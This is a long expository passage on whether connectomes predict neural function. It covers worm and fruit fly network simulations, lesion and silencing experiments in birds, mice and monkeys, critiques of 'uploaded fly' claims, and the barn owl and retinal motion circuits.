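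### How the wiring can still predict the signals

*Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, from the same laboratory, reached a much more favourable conclusion about the wiring. It describes a model trained on part of Randi's data. The model could have connections only where the worm has synapses, and training set the strength and sign of each one to fit the recordings. The researchers then stimulated the model's neurons and compared the results with recordings from worms not used in training. The model predicted those worms' responses 92% as well as real worms' responses predicted each other. It also predicted responses between neurons with no direct synapse, because signals in the model could pass through several neurons.

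The two results are less contradictory than they seem. The later model learned the dynamics of the whole network from recordings, whereas Randi's simulation relied on standard assumptions about timing and dynamics even when its connection strengths were fitted. The scores also measure different things. Suppose the responses of two groups of worms have a correlation of only 0.5. A model that does 92% as well would have a correlation of 0.46, which leaves most of the variation unexplained, although hardly any model could do better when worms vary this much.

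The controls are the most persuasive part. Models with the same number of connections in shuffled positions did much worse, so the real wiring helps. Izquierdo and Beer's model of salt-seeking lacked this comparison. Allowing connections that the worm doesn't have brought no improvement, which suggests that diffusing signals contribute little to the average response. In The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, said that these signals may still be very important for a particular connection and that differences between worms could hide some of their effect. Hannes Buelow of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, who was not involved, pointed out that the model doesn't show where the causes lie, and suggested testing it on a well-understood part of the nervous system.

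The review *Connectomes* describes a plan to use wiring diagrams to make an initial estimate of which neurons can affect each other, and stimulation experiments to measure how strong those effects are.

### A model of changing direction

Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, used a similar combination to study how a worm switches between crawling forwards and backwards. They modelled 15 neurons, chosen mostly because earlier experiments had linked them to one direction or the other. The activity x of each neuron i follows

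τ dxᵢ/dt = f(xᵢ) + β Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ max(0, xⱼ)

The first term describes the neuron by itself, with two resting states, one low (x = −0.8) and one high (x = 1), and a bias that can favour either. With no input and no bias, a neuron settles into the high state if it starts above 0.1 and the low state if it starts below. The second term covers gap junctions, which pull connected neurons towards the same activity. The third covers chemical synapses, which act only when the sending neuron's activity is above zero.

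The wiring diagram determined which connections existed and how strong the gap junctions were. Morrison and Young estimated the signs and strengths of the chemical synapses from 22 recordings. They also fed the model the recorded activity of 112 other neurons that connect to the 15. With this input, the model switched irregularly between forward and backward states much as real worms do, and it matched other statistics of the recordings.

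Morrison and Young adjusted τ to make the model switch as quickly as the real neurons, so the match in speed isn't independent evidence for the model. If almost any neuron's activity partly reflects the worm's direction, the 112 recorded inputs probably gave the model a good deal of information about when to switch. Running the same inputs through shuffled wiring would show how much the connections contribute. The model also omits feedback from the 15 neurons to the 112, and it leaves out PVC and DVA, two neurons closely associated with crawling, because the recordings didn't include those two.

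Even so, experimenters could test whether gap junctions and chemical synapses play different roles in switching, as they do in the model. Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, simulated 279 neurons and also found that the groups that responded together depended strongly on which cells had gap junctions between them. They had to assume the signs of the chemical synapses, but they report that their main findings held with a different set of signs.

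### Why a lost ability need not reside in the silenced part

An animal may lose an ability when a group of neurons is silenced, even if those neurons aren't specifically responsible for it. The transistor lesions in the microprocessor showed that a general-purpose part can look specific to one game. In a living brain, silencing can also disturb a healthy region elsewhere, because neurons adapt to the signals they usually receive and those signals suddenly stop.

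Otchy and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, showed this in songbirds. They studied Nif, a small brain region that sends signals to HVC, which controls song. Temporarily silencing Nif severely disrupted the birds' songs. Destroying it also disrupted the songs, but they recovered within days. If Nif held an essential part of the song, destroying it should have done lasting harm.

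Recordings from HVC explained the difference. Silencing Nif disrupted activity in HVC. After the permanent lesion, that activity returned to normal over the same few days as the song. Otchy and colleagues attribute this to neurons adjusting their sensitivity until they regain their usual level of activity. The birds sang badly because HVC had lost an input it had adapted to, even though it could control the song without that input. In rats, temporarily silencing the motor cortex similarly disrupted a learned movement that recovers by itself after permanent damage to the same area.

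*Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* shows that such effects can spread to both sides of a monkey's brain within half an hour. After researchers silenced the motor cortex on one side with a drug, some premotor neurons stopped firing during movements, and others that had been almost silent produced large bursts.

A behaviour can recover without the circuit returning to its old state. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently silenced many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' songs were badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became very similar to the originals, but some of HVC's activity stayed abnormal. This is another example of degeneracy, since a changed circuit produced the old behaviour.

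### When silencing one part changes nothing

An animal may also keep an ability after losing a part that normally contributes to it. Li and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, trained mice to feel where a pole was, wait, and then lick left or right. During the wait, activity in a frontal movement area already indicated which way the mouse was going to lick. The researchers used light to silence this area during the wait. If they had silenced it on only one side of the brain, the activity quickly returned to the pattern for the correct lick direction when they switched the light off, but it did not return if they had silenced both sides.

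The intact side had evidently restored the plan on the other. When Li and colleagues cut the fibres joining the two hemispheres, each side could still maintain a plan by itself, so a researcher who silenced only one side would have underestimated the role of both.

An older example involves eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, monkeys have only temporary difficulty after losing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, two areas that can trigger rapid eye movements, but lasting difficulty after losing both.

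Testing combinations of neurons would solve this problem in principle, but there are too many to try. The 188 neurons in a worm's head form 17,578 pairs, before counting larger groups, so researchers need an idea of which neurons might compensate for each other. Left-right partners and hubs are obvious places to start. Sar and colleagues cite experiments in which inhibiting several of the worm's hub neurons together disrupted the coordination of activity across its brain. The same problem arises in artificial networks, where parts of a language model can compensate for an ablated one.

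### Activity that tracks a choice without causing it

In monkey studies of decision-making, recording and silencing have given conflicting results. In a standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and looks to one side or the other to report which way most of them are going. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) fire faster as evidence builds up for one choice, as expected if they were weighing the evidence.

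Katz and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from LIP and then silenced it with a drug. The monkeys' judgements of the dots did not measurably change. But when the researchers silenced the middle temporal area, MT, which responds to visual motion, the judgements became much worse, even though MT's activity had been only weakly related to the monkeys' choices. Ranking the two areas by how well their activity predicted the decision would have given the wrong order of importance to the task.

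The drug had worked, since silencing LIP did affect which target the monkeys preferred when they could choose freely. Katz and colleagues also checked whether other areas were gradually taking over, but the lack of effect was stable across trials and sessions. They concluded that LIP's activity in this task may reflect the decision without being needed to make it.

Later experiments complicated this conclusion. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* reports that silencing LIP on one side biased the choices of four monkeys. The bias faded within a session and, over a longer period, from one session to the next. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* notes that some earlier studies found a bias towards the silenced side and another found no effect. A monkey with one working LIP may be in the same position as a mouse with one working frontal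 area. The experiments therefore show that monkeys can judge the dots without LIP on one side, but they leave open what that side contributes when both are working.

The answer may also depend on the task. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* describes work by David Freedman and colleagues in which monkeys sorted moving dots into categories and responded with a hand. Silencing LIP showed that it did help the monkeys evaluate what they saw. But for judgements of number, *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* reports no evidence that this part of the brain was specially necessary, although it contains neurons that respond to number.

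Recording and silencing can be more informative together than separately. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, researchers measured how well electrical signals in four monkeys' visual areas predicted the animals' choices, silenced the local neurons, and measured again. If a signal still predicts the choice after the local neurons are silenced, it must come from somewhere else.

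## Simulating the fruit fly from its wiring diagram

Silencing every combination of neurons in a living animal would take far too many experiments, but in a simulation it takes only computer time. A connectome-constrained model is a simulation whose connections come from a measured map, while the modeller assumes or fits everything else. Randi and colleagues' simulation of the worm predicted real responses worse than a constant guess did. Simulations of the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, have done better. The map of an adult fly's brain has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Experimenters can check a simulation's predictions because geneticists can breed flies in which light activates or silences a single type of neuron.

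### From a map to a simulation

In the two leading fly models, the effect of one neuron on another depends on a weight:

weight = sign × number of synapses × strength of one synapse

The map shows the number of synapses. Whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron depends mainly on which chemical the sending neuron releases. As in the worm, the map doesn't show synaptic strengths or how each neuron responds to its input, so modellers need another source for these.

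Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues found the values missing from the wiring diagram by training a model on a task (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, 2024). Shiu, Sterne and colleagues took almost all of these values from earlier experiments and models, without any training (*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, 2024).

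| | Trained visual system | Untrained whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 45,669 neurons of 64 types | 127,400 neurons |
| From the map | Connections and synapse counts for a small area, repeated across the eye | Connections and synapse counts throughout one brain |
| Source of the signs | Gene activity for transmitters and receptors | Predicted transmitter of each neuron |
| Main assumptions | Cells of one type are identical; none of them spike | All neurons are identical, spike, and stay silent unless driven |
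| Fitted | 734 numbers, by training | One number, the strength of a synapse |

### A visual system trained to detect motion

The part of the fly's brain that processes vision repeats much the same circuit in hundreds of columns, roughly one for each facet of the eye. Lappalainen and colleagues assembled the circuit from several partial maps, assumed that every column was alike and copied it across 721 columns. The voltage V of each neuron i follows

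τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + rᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ max(0, Vⱼ) + light input

Here τ sets how fast the neuron responds, r is its resting voltage, and w is the weight defined above. A neuron affects others only when its voltage is above zero. All cells of a type share τ and r, and all connections between the same two types share one strength per synapse. Five synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell are therefore half as strong as ten, but may be stronger or weaker than five from a Tm3 cell. Without the map, the model would have had more than a million unknown numbers instead of 734.

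To find those numbers, Lappalainen and colleagues showed the model clips from an animated film and trained it to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of movement at each point in the image. A small artificial network computed the estimate from the simulated neurons' activity at the current instant alone, so the simulated neurons had to compare one moment with the next. Training used no recordings from flies.

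The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more to brightening and others to darkening. Experiments had established this preference for 32 cell types. The median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32, and the best single model was right for 30.

The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion. T4 responds to moving bright edges and T5 to moving dark ones, and each comes in four subtypes for the four main directions. The models were also right that the neurons feeding T4 and T5 do not prefer a direction. In the models, T4c, the subtype that prefers upward motion, receives fast excitation from the centre of its patch of the image and slower inhibition from just above.

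Suppose an edge takes 50 milliseconds to cross from one of these spots to the other, and the inhibition takes 50 milliseconds longer to act than the excitation. An edge moving up reaches the centre first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives 100 milliseconds later. An edge moving down reaches the upper spot first, so the inhibition arrives together with the excitation and cancels it. Physiologists had already found fast excitation and delayed, spatially offset inhibition in real T4 cells, so the model's mechanism matched known results. The model also made at least one clear error, predicting that a flash raises the voltage of a cell type called Tm4, when it actually lowers it.

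The predictions depended on both the map and the training. With the full map but random values for the 734 numbers, the models still predicted which cells prefer brightening or darkening, but they poorly predicted how cells respond to the direction of motion. With training but only a list of which cell types connect, they predicted activity poorly. Accurate predictions of whether cells prefer brightening or darkening required the signs of the connections, and accurate predictions of preferred direction also required the synapse counts.

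### Equally good models that disagree

Training did not always lead to the same mechanism. The 50 versions fell into three groups according to the behaviour of T4c:

| T4c in the model | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preference | 5.357 |

A network that always outputs no movement scores 5.77, so the first two groups' scores differ by only about 4% of the improvement over that baseline. The groups differ because of two types of inhibitory cell, Mi4 and Mi9, which sit on opposite sides of T4c's patch. In the fly, Mi4 responds to brightening and Mi9 to darkening. In the downward group, the two cell types had swapped preferences, so inhibition for a bright edge came from the wrong side.

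The task score could hardly distinguish these mechanisms, but one recording from T4c would. The models in which T4c prefers upward motion also have the right preferences for Mi4 and Mi9.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* examines how many recordings a larger circuit would need. They treated one simulated network as the "brain" and gave a second network the same wiring but unknown cell properties. They trained the second to match the activity of a few neurons in the first, then checked its predictions for the rest. Two of the test networks used real fly wiring, one from a larva's movement circuit and the other from the adult's compass, a ring of cells that tracks which way the fly is facing.

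Recording a small number of neurons was enough to predict the others well above chance. The number needed depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on how many neurons it had. This fits Gao and Ganguli's argument that the complexity of the task matters more than the size of the circuit. A compass circuit's activity has few dimensions because it mostly represents a single heading, so recording a few cells should help predict much of the rest, even in a large ring. The predictions failed when the second network lacked the wiring, which supports using the wiring diagram to make each recording more informative. The theory can also indicate which neurons to record first.

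Lappalainen and colleagues also found that a network's activity is easier to predict from its wiring when the wiring is sparse. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict each network's activity from its wiring and its task. The median correlation between predicted and true responses was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. A sparse network has fewer unknown connection strengths, and so fewer ways to do the task. When the wiring diagram also included rough connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density.

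### A whole brain with one adjustable number

In Shiu and colleagues' model, each neuron starts at −52 millivolts, fires when it reaches −45, and then resets. The fitted number is the 0.275 millivolts that each spike adds, per synapse, to the receiving neuron's input. This input fades within milliseconds, so by the model's equations one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.043 millivolts. A resting neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, which takes about 160 excitatory synapses acting at once, or fewer acting repeatedly.

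To study feeding, they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, the motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. Then they silenced each of the 200 most responsive neurons in turn. Of the model's 127,400 neurons, this left 14 that responded to sugar and seemed both sufficient and necessary for MN9 to fire.

Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could check in real flies, 91% held. Many of the correct predictions came from one experiment, in which the researchers activated 106 cell types one at a time and watched for the proboscis to extend. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but answering "no" every time would have been right about 92. On the remaining predictions, the model's accuracy was 84%. The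 more impressive result is that the model found ten of the 14 effective types with one false alarm.

Some of the model's predictions were surprising. Researchers had linked Ir94e taste neurons to attraction to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not when sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed both points. In the antenna-cleaning circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would excite it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons blocked the second group. From the synapse counts alone, one would probably have expected both groups to excite the cell strongly.

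The model's failures have identifiable causes. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, probably because Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron and so frees the feeding circuit from inhibition. The model missed this effect because its neurons are all silent until stimulated, which leaves no inhibition to remove. It also missed the role of Usnea, a cell type that seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the fly's wiring diagram omits, as the worm's does.

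### Adding a nerve cord and a body

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, applied the same settings to the wiring diagram of another fly, without fitting anything to its 172,433 neurons. This diagram also includes the nerve cord that controls the legs. They wrote down criteria in advance for 15 pathways with known roles. Each pathway had to meet its criteria with the real wiring and fail them when they shuffled every neuron's partners but kept its number of connections and their signs.

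Seven pathways passed. Among the tested pathways onto identified neurons, those that supplied at least about 2% of the target's input synapses worked at some level of stimulation, and the seven that supplied 0.03% or less did not. This rule could help experimenters decide when to trust a wiring diagram, but the 2% figure depends on the model's synaptic strength and firing threshold.

Several of the other pathways show what the model lacks. The giant fibre triggers the fly's escape jump partly through an electrical connection that the map doesn't include, and the pathway worked once Minnick and colleagues added one by hand. A steering neuron called DNa02 turns a real fly by shortening the strides on one side. The model has no baseline activity for DNa02 to reduce, so the simulated fly turned the wrong way.

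With the same settings, the second fly's map also gave a weaker feeding response than the first. Sugar neurons firing 100 times a second reliably activated MN9 in the first map, but in the second MN9 stayed silent at that rate and fired only 1.9 times a second when the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second. The difference may come as much from how the maps were made as from the flies themselves. In the second map, the software found about a fifth as many output synapses for each Kenyon cell, a type of cell that helps the fly remember odours.

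The simulation made a larger error with odours. In a real fly, 5% to 10% of the Kenyon cells respond to an odour, but in the simulation 68% did, and they kept firing after the odour had gone. This was partly because software had predicted the wrong transmitter for a cell that normally inhibits the Kenyon cells, but the main cause was a self-sustaining loop earlier in the odour pathway. Minnick and colleagues had to reduce one class of connection to 15% of its strength to bring the response into the normal range.

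They then put the network in a simulated body. In nine arenas with walls, the fly reached 95% of odour sources, while a fly with shuffled wiring reached 18%. When they replayed the same leg commands without sensory feedback, the fly reached 2%. However, a hand-written rule computed the direction of each turn from the difference in odour between left and right. The network supplied only a single number for how strongly the fly should approach, which averaged 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the shuffled wiring. In a simpler arena with three sources, the shuffled fly reached an average of 2.55 when this number was fixed at 1.44. A fly without a mushroom body, the structure that contains the Kenyon cells, reached all three.

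### Predicting function directly from the map

Some researchers infer a cell's function from the map without simulation. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, worked out which parts of the image reach three types of Dm3 cell and three types of TmY cell. He concluded that they respond to the orientation of lines and edges and help the fly see shapes. The review *Connectomes* reports that recordings from living flies later confirmed the prediction for Dm3. It also describes two types of neuron with mirror-image wiring, where each takes input from one of two visual cell types and inhibits the other. The pattern suggested a toggle switch, and experiments later showed that aggression in flies depends on it.

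Wiring predicts some properties of neurons better than others. Currier and Clandinin (2025), in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, measured the visual responses of 91 types of fly neuron and compared them with predictions from the wiring diagram. The predictions were accurate for orientation but surprisingly poor for the size of the image area each cell responds to. A few strong inputs influenced a cell far more than their share of the synapses would suggest. Both leading models assume that, for connections between the same types, ten synapses are always twice as strong as five, and this result is evidence against that assumption.

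### Comparing real wiring with shuffled wiring

The usual evidence that wiring matters is that a model with the real wiring beats one with null wiring, a shuffled or rewired version used as a control. Shiu and colleagues did this by shuffling the connection weights. Sugar neurons then activated MN9 in one simulation out of 100, compared with all of them for the real weights. But they had set their one free parameter so that sugar would drive MN9 with the real wiring, and the shuffled brains inherited it. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, examines how much this kind of tuning can distort the result, using three ways of making the comparison:

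1. **Shared settings.** Adjust the unmeasured quantities until the real wiring works, then use the same values for the shuffled wiring. This is common practice, and it is like fitting a bicycle to one rider and then timing everyone else on it.
2. **Separate settings.** Give each wiring the settings that suit it best.
3. **Separate settings within measured limits.** Do the same, but allow only values that agree with independent measurements of real flies.

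Sharing the settings favours the real wiring even if it has no advantage. Suppose two wirings are equally good and we keep only the settings at which the first scores above some threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first will appear better by

σ(1 − ρ)λ

where σ is the spread of the scores across settings and ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores. λ depends on how many settings pass, and is 0.88 if 45% pass and about 2.06 if 5% do. With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, the false advantage is about 0.018 in the first case and 0.041 in the second. Liu confirmed the effect by labelling one shuffled wiring "real" and comparing it with other shuffled wirings. The one with the label tended to win.

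Liu then tested claims about the fly's mushroom body and compass. In the mushroom body, dopamine neurons signal reward or punishment by changing the connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons. The numbers below are the real wiring's score minus the null wiring's score.

| Claim | Shared settings | Separate settings | Within measured limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping reward and punishment signals apart improves learning | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
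| The compass needs its real wiring to remember a heading | +0.72 | At least +0.59 | No measured limits to apply |
| The real wiring from Kenyon cells to output neurons improves memory | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

The first two claims held in every comparison that Liu could make. The third reversed because of one unmeasured quantity, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype. In the model, the real wiring performed better than the wiring it was compared with when this share was below about 15%, and worse when it was above about 22%.

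The α′β′ share of active cells can be estimated from recordings. A typical odour activates about 10% of the 1,771 αβ cells, 30% of the 917 α′β′ cells and 7% of the 2,489 γ cells, or roughly 177, 275 and 174 cells, so the α′β′ share is about 44%. Near that value, the model with the real wiring learned at only one of 120 settings, while shuffled wirings learned at about a third. Real flies learn odours with this wiring, so the model must be missing something or be testing the wrong kind of learning. Keeping only the settings at which the model works would have hidden this problem.

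Liu also made a mirror image of the visual system's wiring, which can do the motion task almost as well as the original if its other settings suit it. When the wirings shared settings, error rose by 32% for the mirror image but only 7% for a shuffled wiring that destroyed the spatial pattern of connections. The mirror image did worse than the shuffled wiring in all 50 versions of the model, and retraining it for 20,000 steps reduced the added error but didn't change the ranking. So a null wiring can perform worse because it needs different settings, even when it could do the task.

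Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, found that conclusions about mechanism also vary among the 50 versions. Adding one cell type at a time, Dhawan looked for a small set that could reproduce normal T4 and T5 tuning on its own, and found such a set in 25 of the versions. Blocking the output of T4 and T5 severely impaired motion detection in 40 versions, so the other ten could do much of the task some other way. Dhawan also used a shortcut to estimate how much each connection matters. The estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects when the estimate was based on the same method of disabling connections as the measurements, but only 0.13 when it was based on a different method.

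The model also fails to reproduce an illusion in which flies turn in response to a stationary pattern of repeated gradients from dark to light. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 versions would register the same motion as a fly, whichever way the gradients ran, but none did. Like flies, the model did respond as if motion were reversed when a pattern flipped between bright and dark as it moved. Ordinary artificial networks trained on the same task did too, so this success provides little evidence about the wiring.

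### Whether a working simulation counts as understanding

Of the standards set out earlier, the fly models do best on prediction. They predicted responses that nobody had used to build them, and some of Shiu and colleagues' predictions were about the effects of activating or silencing cells. The models do worse as replacements for a part of the fly, because their inputs and outputs still pass through rules or decoders that the modellers supplied. Repair is a harder test because the 50 visual models perform similarly but differ in which cells they need, so a researcher planning to fix a fault would need to know which model the fly resembles.

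Neither model is a short description, but Lappalainen and colleagues used theirs to find a short explanation of T4c's response to new stimuli. The cell receives fast excitation from the centre and delayed inhibition from one side. They found this by examining the input currents in a simulation that already worked. Shiu and colleagues identified their 14 cells by silencing neurons one at a time. Both results are steps towards the simpler accounts that Gao and Ganguli asked for.

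*Linking structure and function*, a 2025 commentary in Nature Methods, argues that fly maps already show that researchers can predict function from structure. That seems right for pathways with known inputs and outputs. But in both leading models, the researchers first chose a function (motion detection or feeding), then used the map to work out how the neurons carry it out.

### Claims of an uploaded fly

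In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, grooming itself and eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross described a complete brain emulation connected to a simulated body. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who had advised Eon, said he had warned the company not to claim it had uploaded a fly without very good evidence.

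Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain is mainly Shiu and colleagues' model, with activity from Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model fed into it. A few neurons control turning, speed, grooming and feeding, and the team chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The walking comes from separate controllers trained to imitate real flies. Eon Systems calls the visual activity "decorative" because it has little effect on behaviour, and warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone is enough. The realistic walking is therefore no evidence that the brain model is right. Tuthill and colleagues showed this by making a simulated fly walk with a worm's connectome.

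The Carboncopies Foundation, which works on brain emulation, uses the term "emulation" only for a system that reproduces all relevant behaviours of the original by recreating its internal dynamics. Eon's fly has a handful of behaviours and largely lacks learning and internal states such as hunger, so it does not meet this definition.

A second wave of demonstrations followed the release of a map of the male fly's whole central nervous system in 2026, including videos of fly brains supposedly playing computer games and controlling a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault writes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that most of the demonstrations whose source he could find lack a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the *Beat Saber* demonstration, which played a game of hitting blocks in time to music, said it was overtrained on a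 single track, did not generalize to others and made little use of its visual input.

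## Small circuits that were worked out from their parts

Fly simulations produced many correct predictions, but for most of the fly's brain nobody can yet say what procedure the neurons follow. For a few small circuits, researchers can say what the circuit computes, what steps it takes and which cells carry out each step. The best-known example is the barn owl's system for locating sounds.

### How a barn owl locates a sound

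A barn owl can catch a mouse in complete darkness by hearing it. A sound from one side reaches the nearer ear first, and for a distant source the delay is

Δt = d sin θ / c

where d is the distance between the ears, θ is the angle from straight ahead and c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres a second. For ears 5 centimetres apart and a sound 30 degrees to the right, the delay is 0.05 × 0.5 / 343 seconds, or about 73 microseconds (millionths of a second). A spike lasts about 1,000 microseconds, so the owl has to measure a delay of about a fourteenth of a spike.

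In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit to explain how people locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. Fibres from the two ears run towards each other past a row of cells, and each cell fires only when spikes from both sides arrive together. If the sound comes from the right, the right ear's spike sets off first and travels further along the row before it meets the left ear's spike. The position of the cell where they meet therefore indicates the direction of the sound. The fibres act as delay lines and the cells as coincidence detectors.

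Masakazu Konishi's laboratory at Caltech traced the owl's version of the circuit by starting with behaviour and working back towards the ears. In 1978 Eric Knudsen and Konishi found midbrain neurons that each responded to sounds from one region of space and that together formed a map. Andrew Moiseff and Konishi then played sounds through earphones and found that changing only the time difference between the ears changed both the neurons' responses and how far the owl turned its head. In 1984 Terry Takahashi, Moiseff and Konishi numbed one of the two relay stations that receive signals from the ear. The midbrain neurons lost their sensitivity to time differences but kept their sensitivity to differences in loudness. Numbing the other station had the opposite effect, so the researchers knew which pathway to follow for time differences.

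In 1990 Catherine Carr and Konishi described the circuit at the next stop on that pathway, the nucleus laminaris. Fibres carrying signals from one ear enter it from above, and fibres from the other ear enter from below. During a pure tone, the spikes keep in step with the sound wave, so Carr and Konishi could measure how late the spikes arrived at each depth. The delay grew steadily, by about 160 microseconds over a thickness of 700 micrometres. That increase matches the range of delays an owl hears.

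Their test of the coincidence detectors was especially good. They played a tone to each ear separately and recorded when each cell spiked. From these two measurements they worked out which delay between the ears would make the inputs coincide. When they played the tone to both ears, the cells fired most at that delay, with about twice as many spikes as for one ear alone. At unfavourable delays the cells fired less than for one ear.

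The numbers are consistent in a simplified layout where the two signals meet in the middle when the sound is straight ahead. Spikes travel through the nucleus at about 4.4 micrometres per microsecond. A delay of 73 microseconds moves the meeting point by half of 4.4 × 73, or about 160 micrometres, because the shift lengthens one path and shortens the other by the same amount.

The circuit also has a flaw that the model predicts. A tone of 5,000 hertz repeats every 200 microseconds, so a cell tuned to a delay of 73 microseconds responds equally well to −127 microseconds, which corresponds to a sound about 60 degrees to the other side. At 4,000 hertz the false match falls at −177 microseconds, but the true match stays at 73. Neurons further along the pathway combine many frequencies, and only the true delay matches at all of them.

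Jeffress devised his model to explain human hearing, and it became the standard account for mammals, but it fits recordings from owls better than recordings from mammals. In 2002 Antje Brand and colleagues studied gerbils, whose heads produce delays between the ears of up to about 120 microseconds. Many of the cells that compare the two ears responded best to longer delays, which would be useless in a map where the most active cell marks the direction. Within the gerbil's natural range, though, each cell's firing rate changes steeply with the delay, so the animal could tell direction by comparing total activity on the two sides of its brain. When Brand and colleagues blocked inhibition with a drug, the preferred delays moved to around zero, which suggested that precisely timed inhibition sets them. Later recordings cast doubt on that explanation, but they did not show a map like the owl's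 in mammals either.

### Why the retina cancels motion in one direction

Barlow and Levick (1965), in *The Mechanism of Directionally Selective Units in Rabbit's Retina*, recorded from ganglion cells, whose fibres carry signals from the eye to the brain. They had no wiring diagram and no accepted theory to test. Some ganglion cells fire strongly when a spot moves across their patch of the image in one direction (the preferred direction) and hardly at all when it moves the opposite way (the null direction).

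They first ruled out a flaw in the eye's optics, because cells responding to the same place preferred different directions. They also ruled out differences across the patch in how long the response took to start. Next they flashed two spots in succession, expecting the order to matter, but the results were inconsistent, and they decided they didn't know where to put the spots. So they moved an edge behind a slit and narrowed the slit until the cell responded the same way to both directions. The limit was between a tenth and four tenths of a degree, in cells whose whole patch was several degrees across, so the mechanism had to be small and repeated perhaps a dozen times or more in each patch. When they repeated the two-spot experiment with narrow slits close together, the order mattered as they had expected.

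Barlow and Levick considered two procedures. In the first, the signal from one spot is delayed so that it coincides with the signal from the next, and the cell detects the conjunction. In the second, the cell responds to any light unless a signal from the neighbouring spot has just vetoed the response. In the null direction, a veto should push the response below what the two spots produce separately, while a missing conjunction should just not raise it above that level.

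With slits about 0.3 degrees apart, darkening one slit produced 9.1 spikes on average and darkening the other produced 4.1, a total of 13.2. Darkening both in the null order produced 3.2, so there was a veto. Darkening both in the preferred order produced 19.8, more than the total, so there was also some reinforcement. Barlow and Levick judged the veto more important.

In a made-up example of the veto, patches A and B are a quarter of a degree apart, and the preferred direction runs from A to B. Light on B blocks signals from A for 200 milliseconds, but light on A does not block signals from B.

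| Movement | Light arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred, 5 degrees a second | A at 0 ms, B at 50 ms | A's signal gets through before the block begins, then B's gets through |
| Null, 5 degrees a second | B at 0 ms, A at 50 ms | The block stops A's signal |
| Null, 0.7 degrees a second | B at 0 ms, A at about 360 ms | The block has worn off, so A's signal gets through |

In the second row, the patch crossed before B blocks B's own signal in the same way, so the cell stays silent throughout. The third row matches Barlow and Levick's observation that cells did respond to null motion at about 0.7 degrees a second. The cells also responded when a spot moving in the null direction paused and then started again.

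Barlow and Levick also used their recordings to guess which cells were involved. A patch that has been vetoed can still veto the next one, so the blocking signal must branch off before the point where a veto acts. They suggested that the blocking is done by horizontal cells, which run sideways near the light receptors. The main source of the inhibition is actually the starburst amacrine cell, which lies deeper in the retina. Barlow and Levick had tentatively given amacrine cells a different job. They identified the procedure correctly despite being wrong about the cells, as one might expect if the hardware only loosely constrains the procedure.

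By 2010 physiologists knew that inhibition was stronger from starburst cells on the null side, where null motion enters. They didn't know whether those cells made more synapses or stronger ones, and studies with light microscopes disagreed. Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk (2011) settled the question in *Wiring specificity in the direction-selectivity circuit of the retina* by recording from a piece of mouse retina and then mapping it. They had to record first because a ganglion cell's shape does not show which direction it prefers. They imaged 634 cells while bars moved in eight directions and found 25 that were direction-selective. Then they preserved the tissue, photographed it with an electron microscope and used the pattern of blood vessels to find the same cells again.

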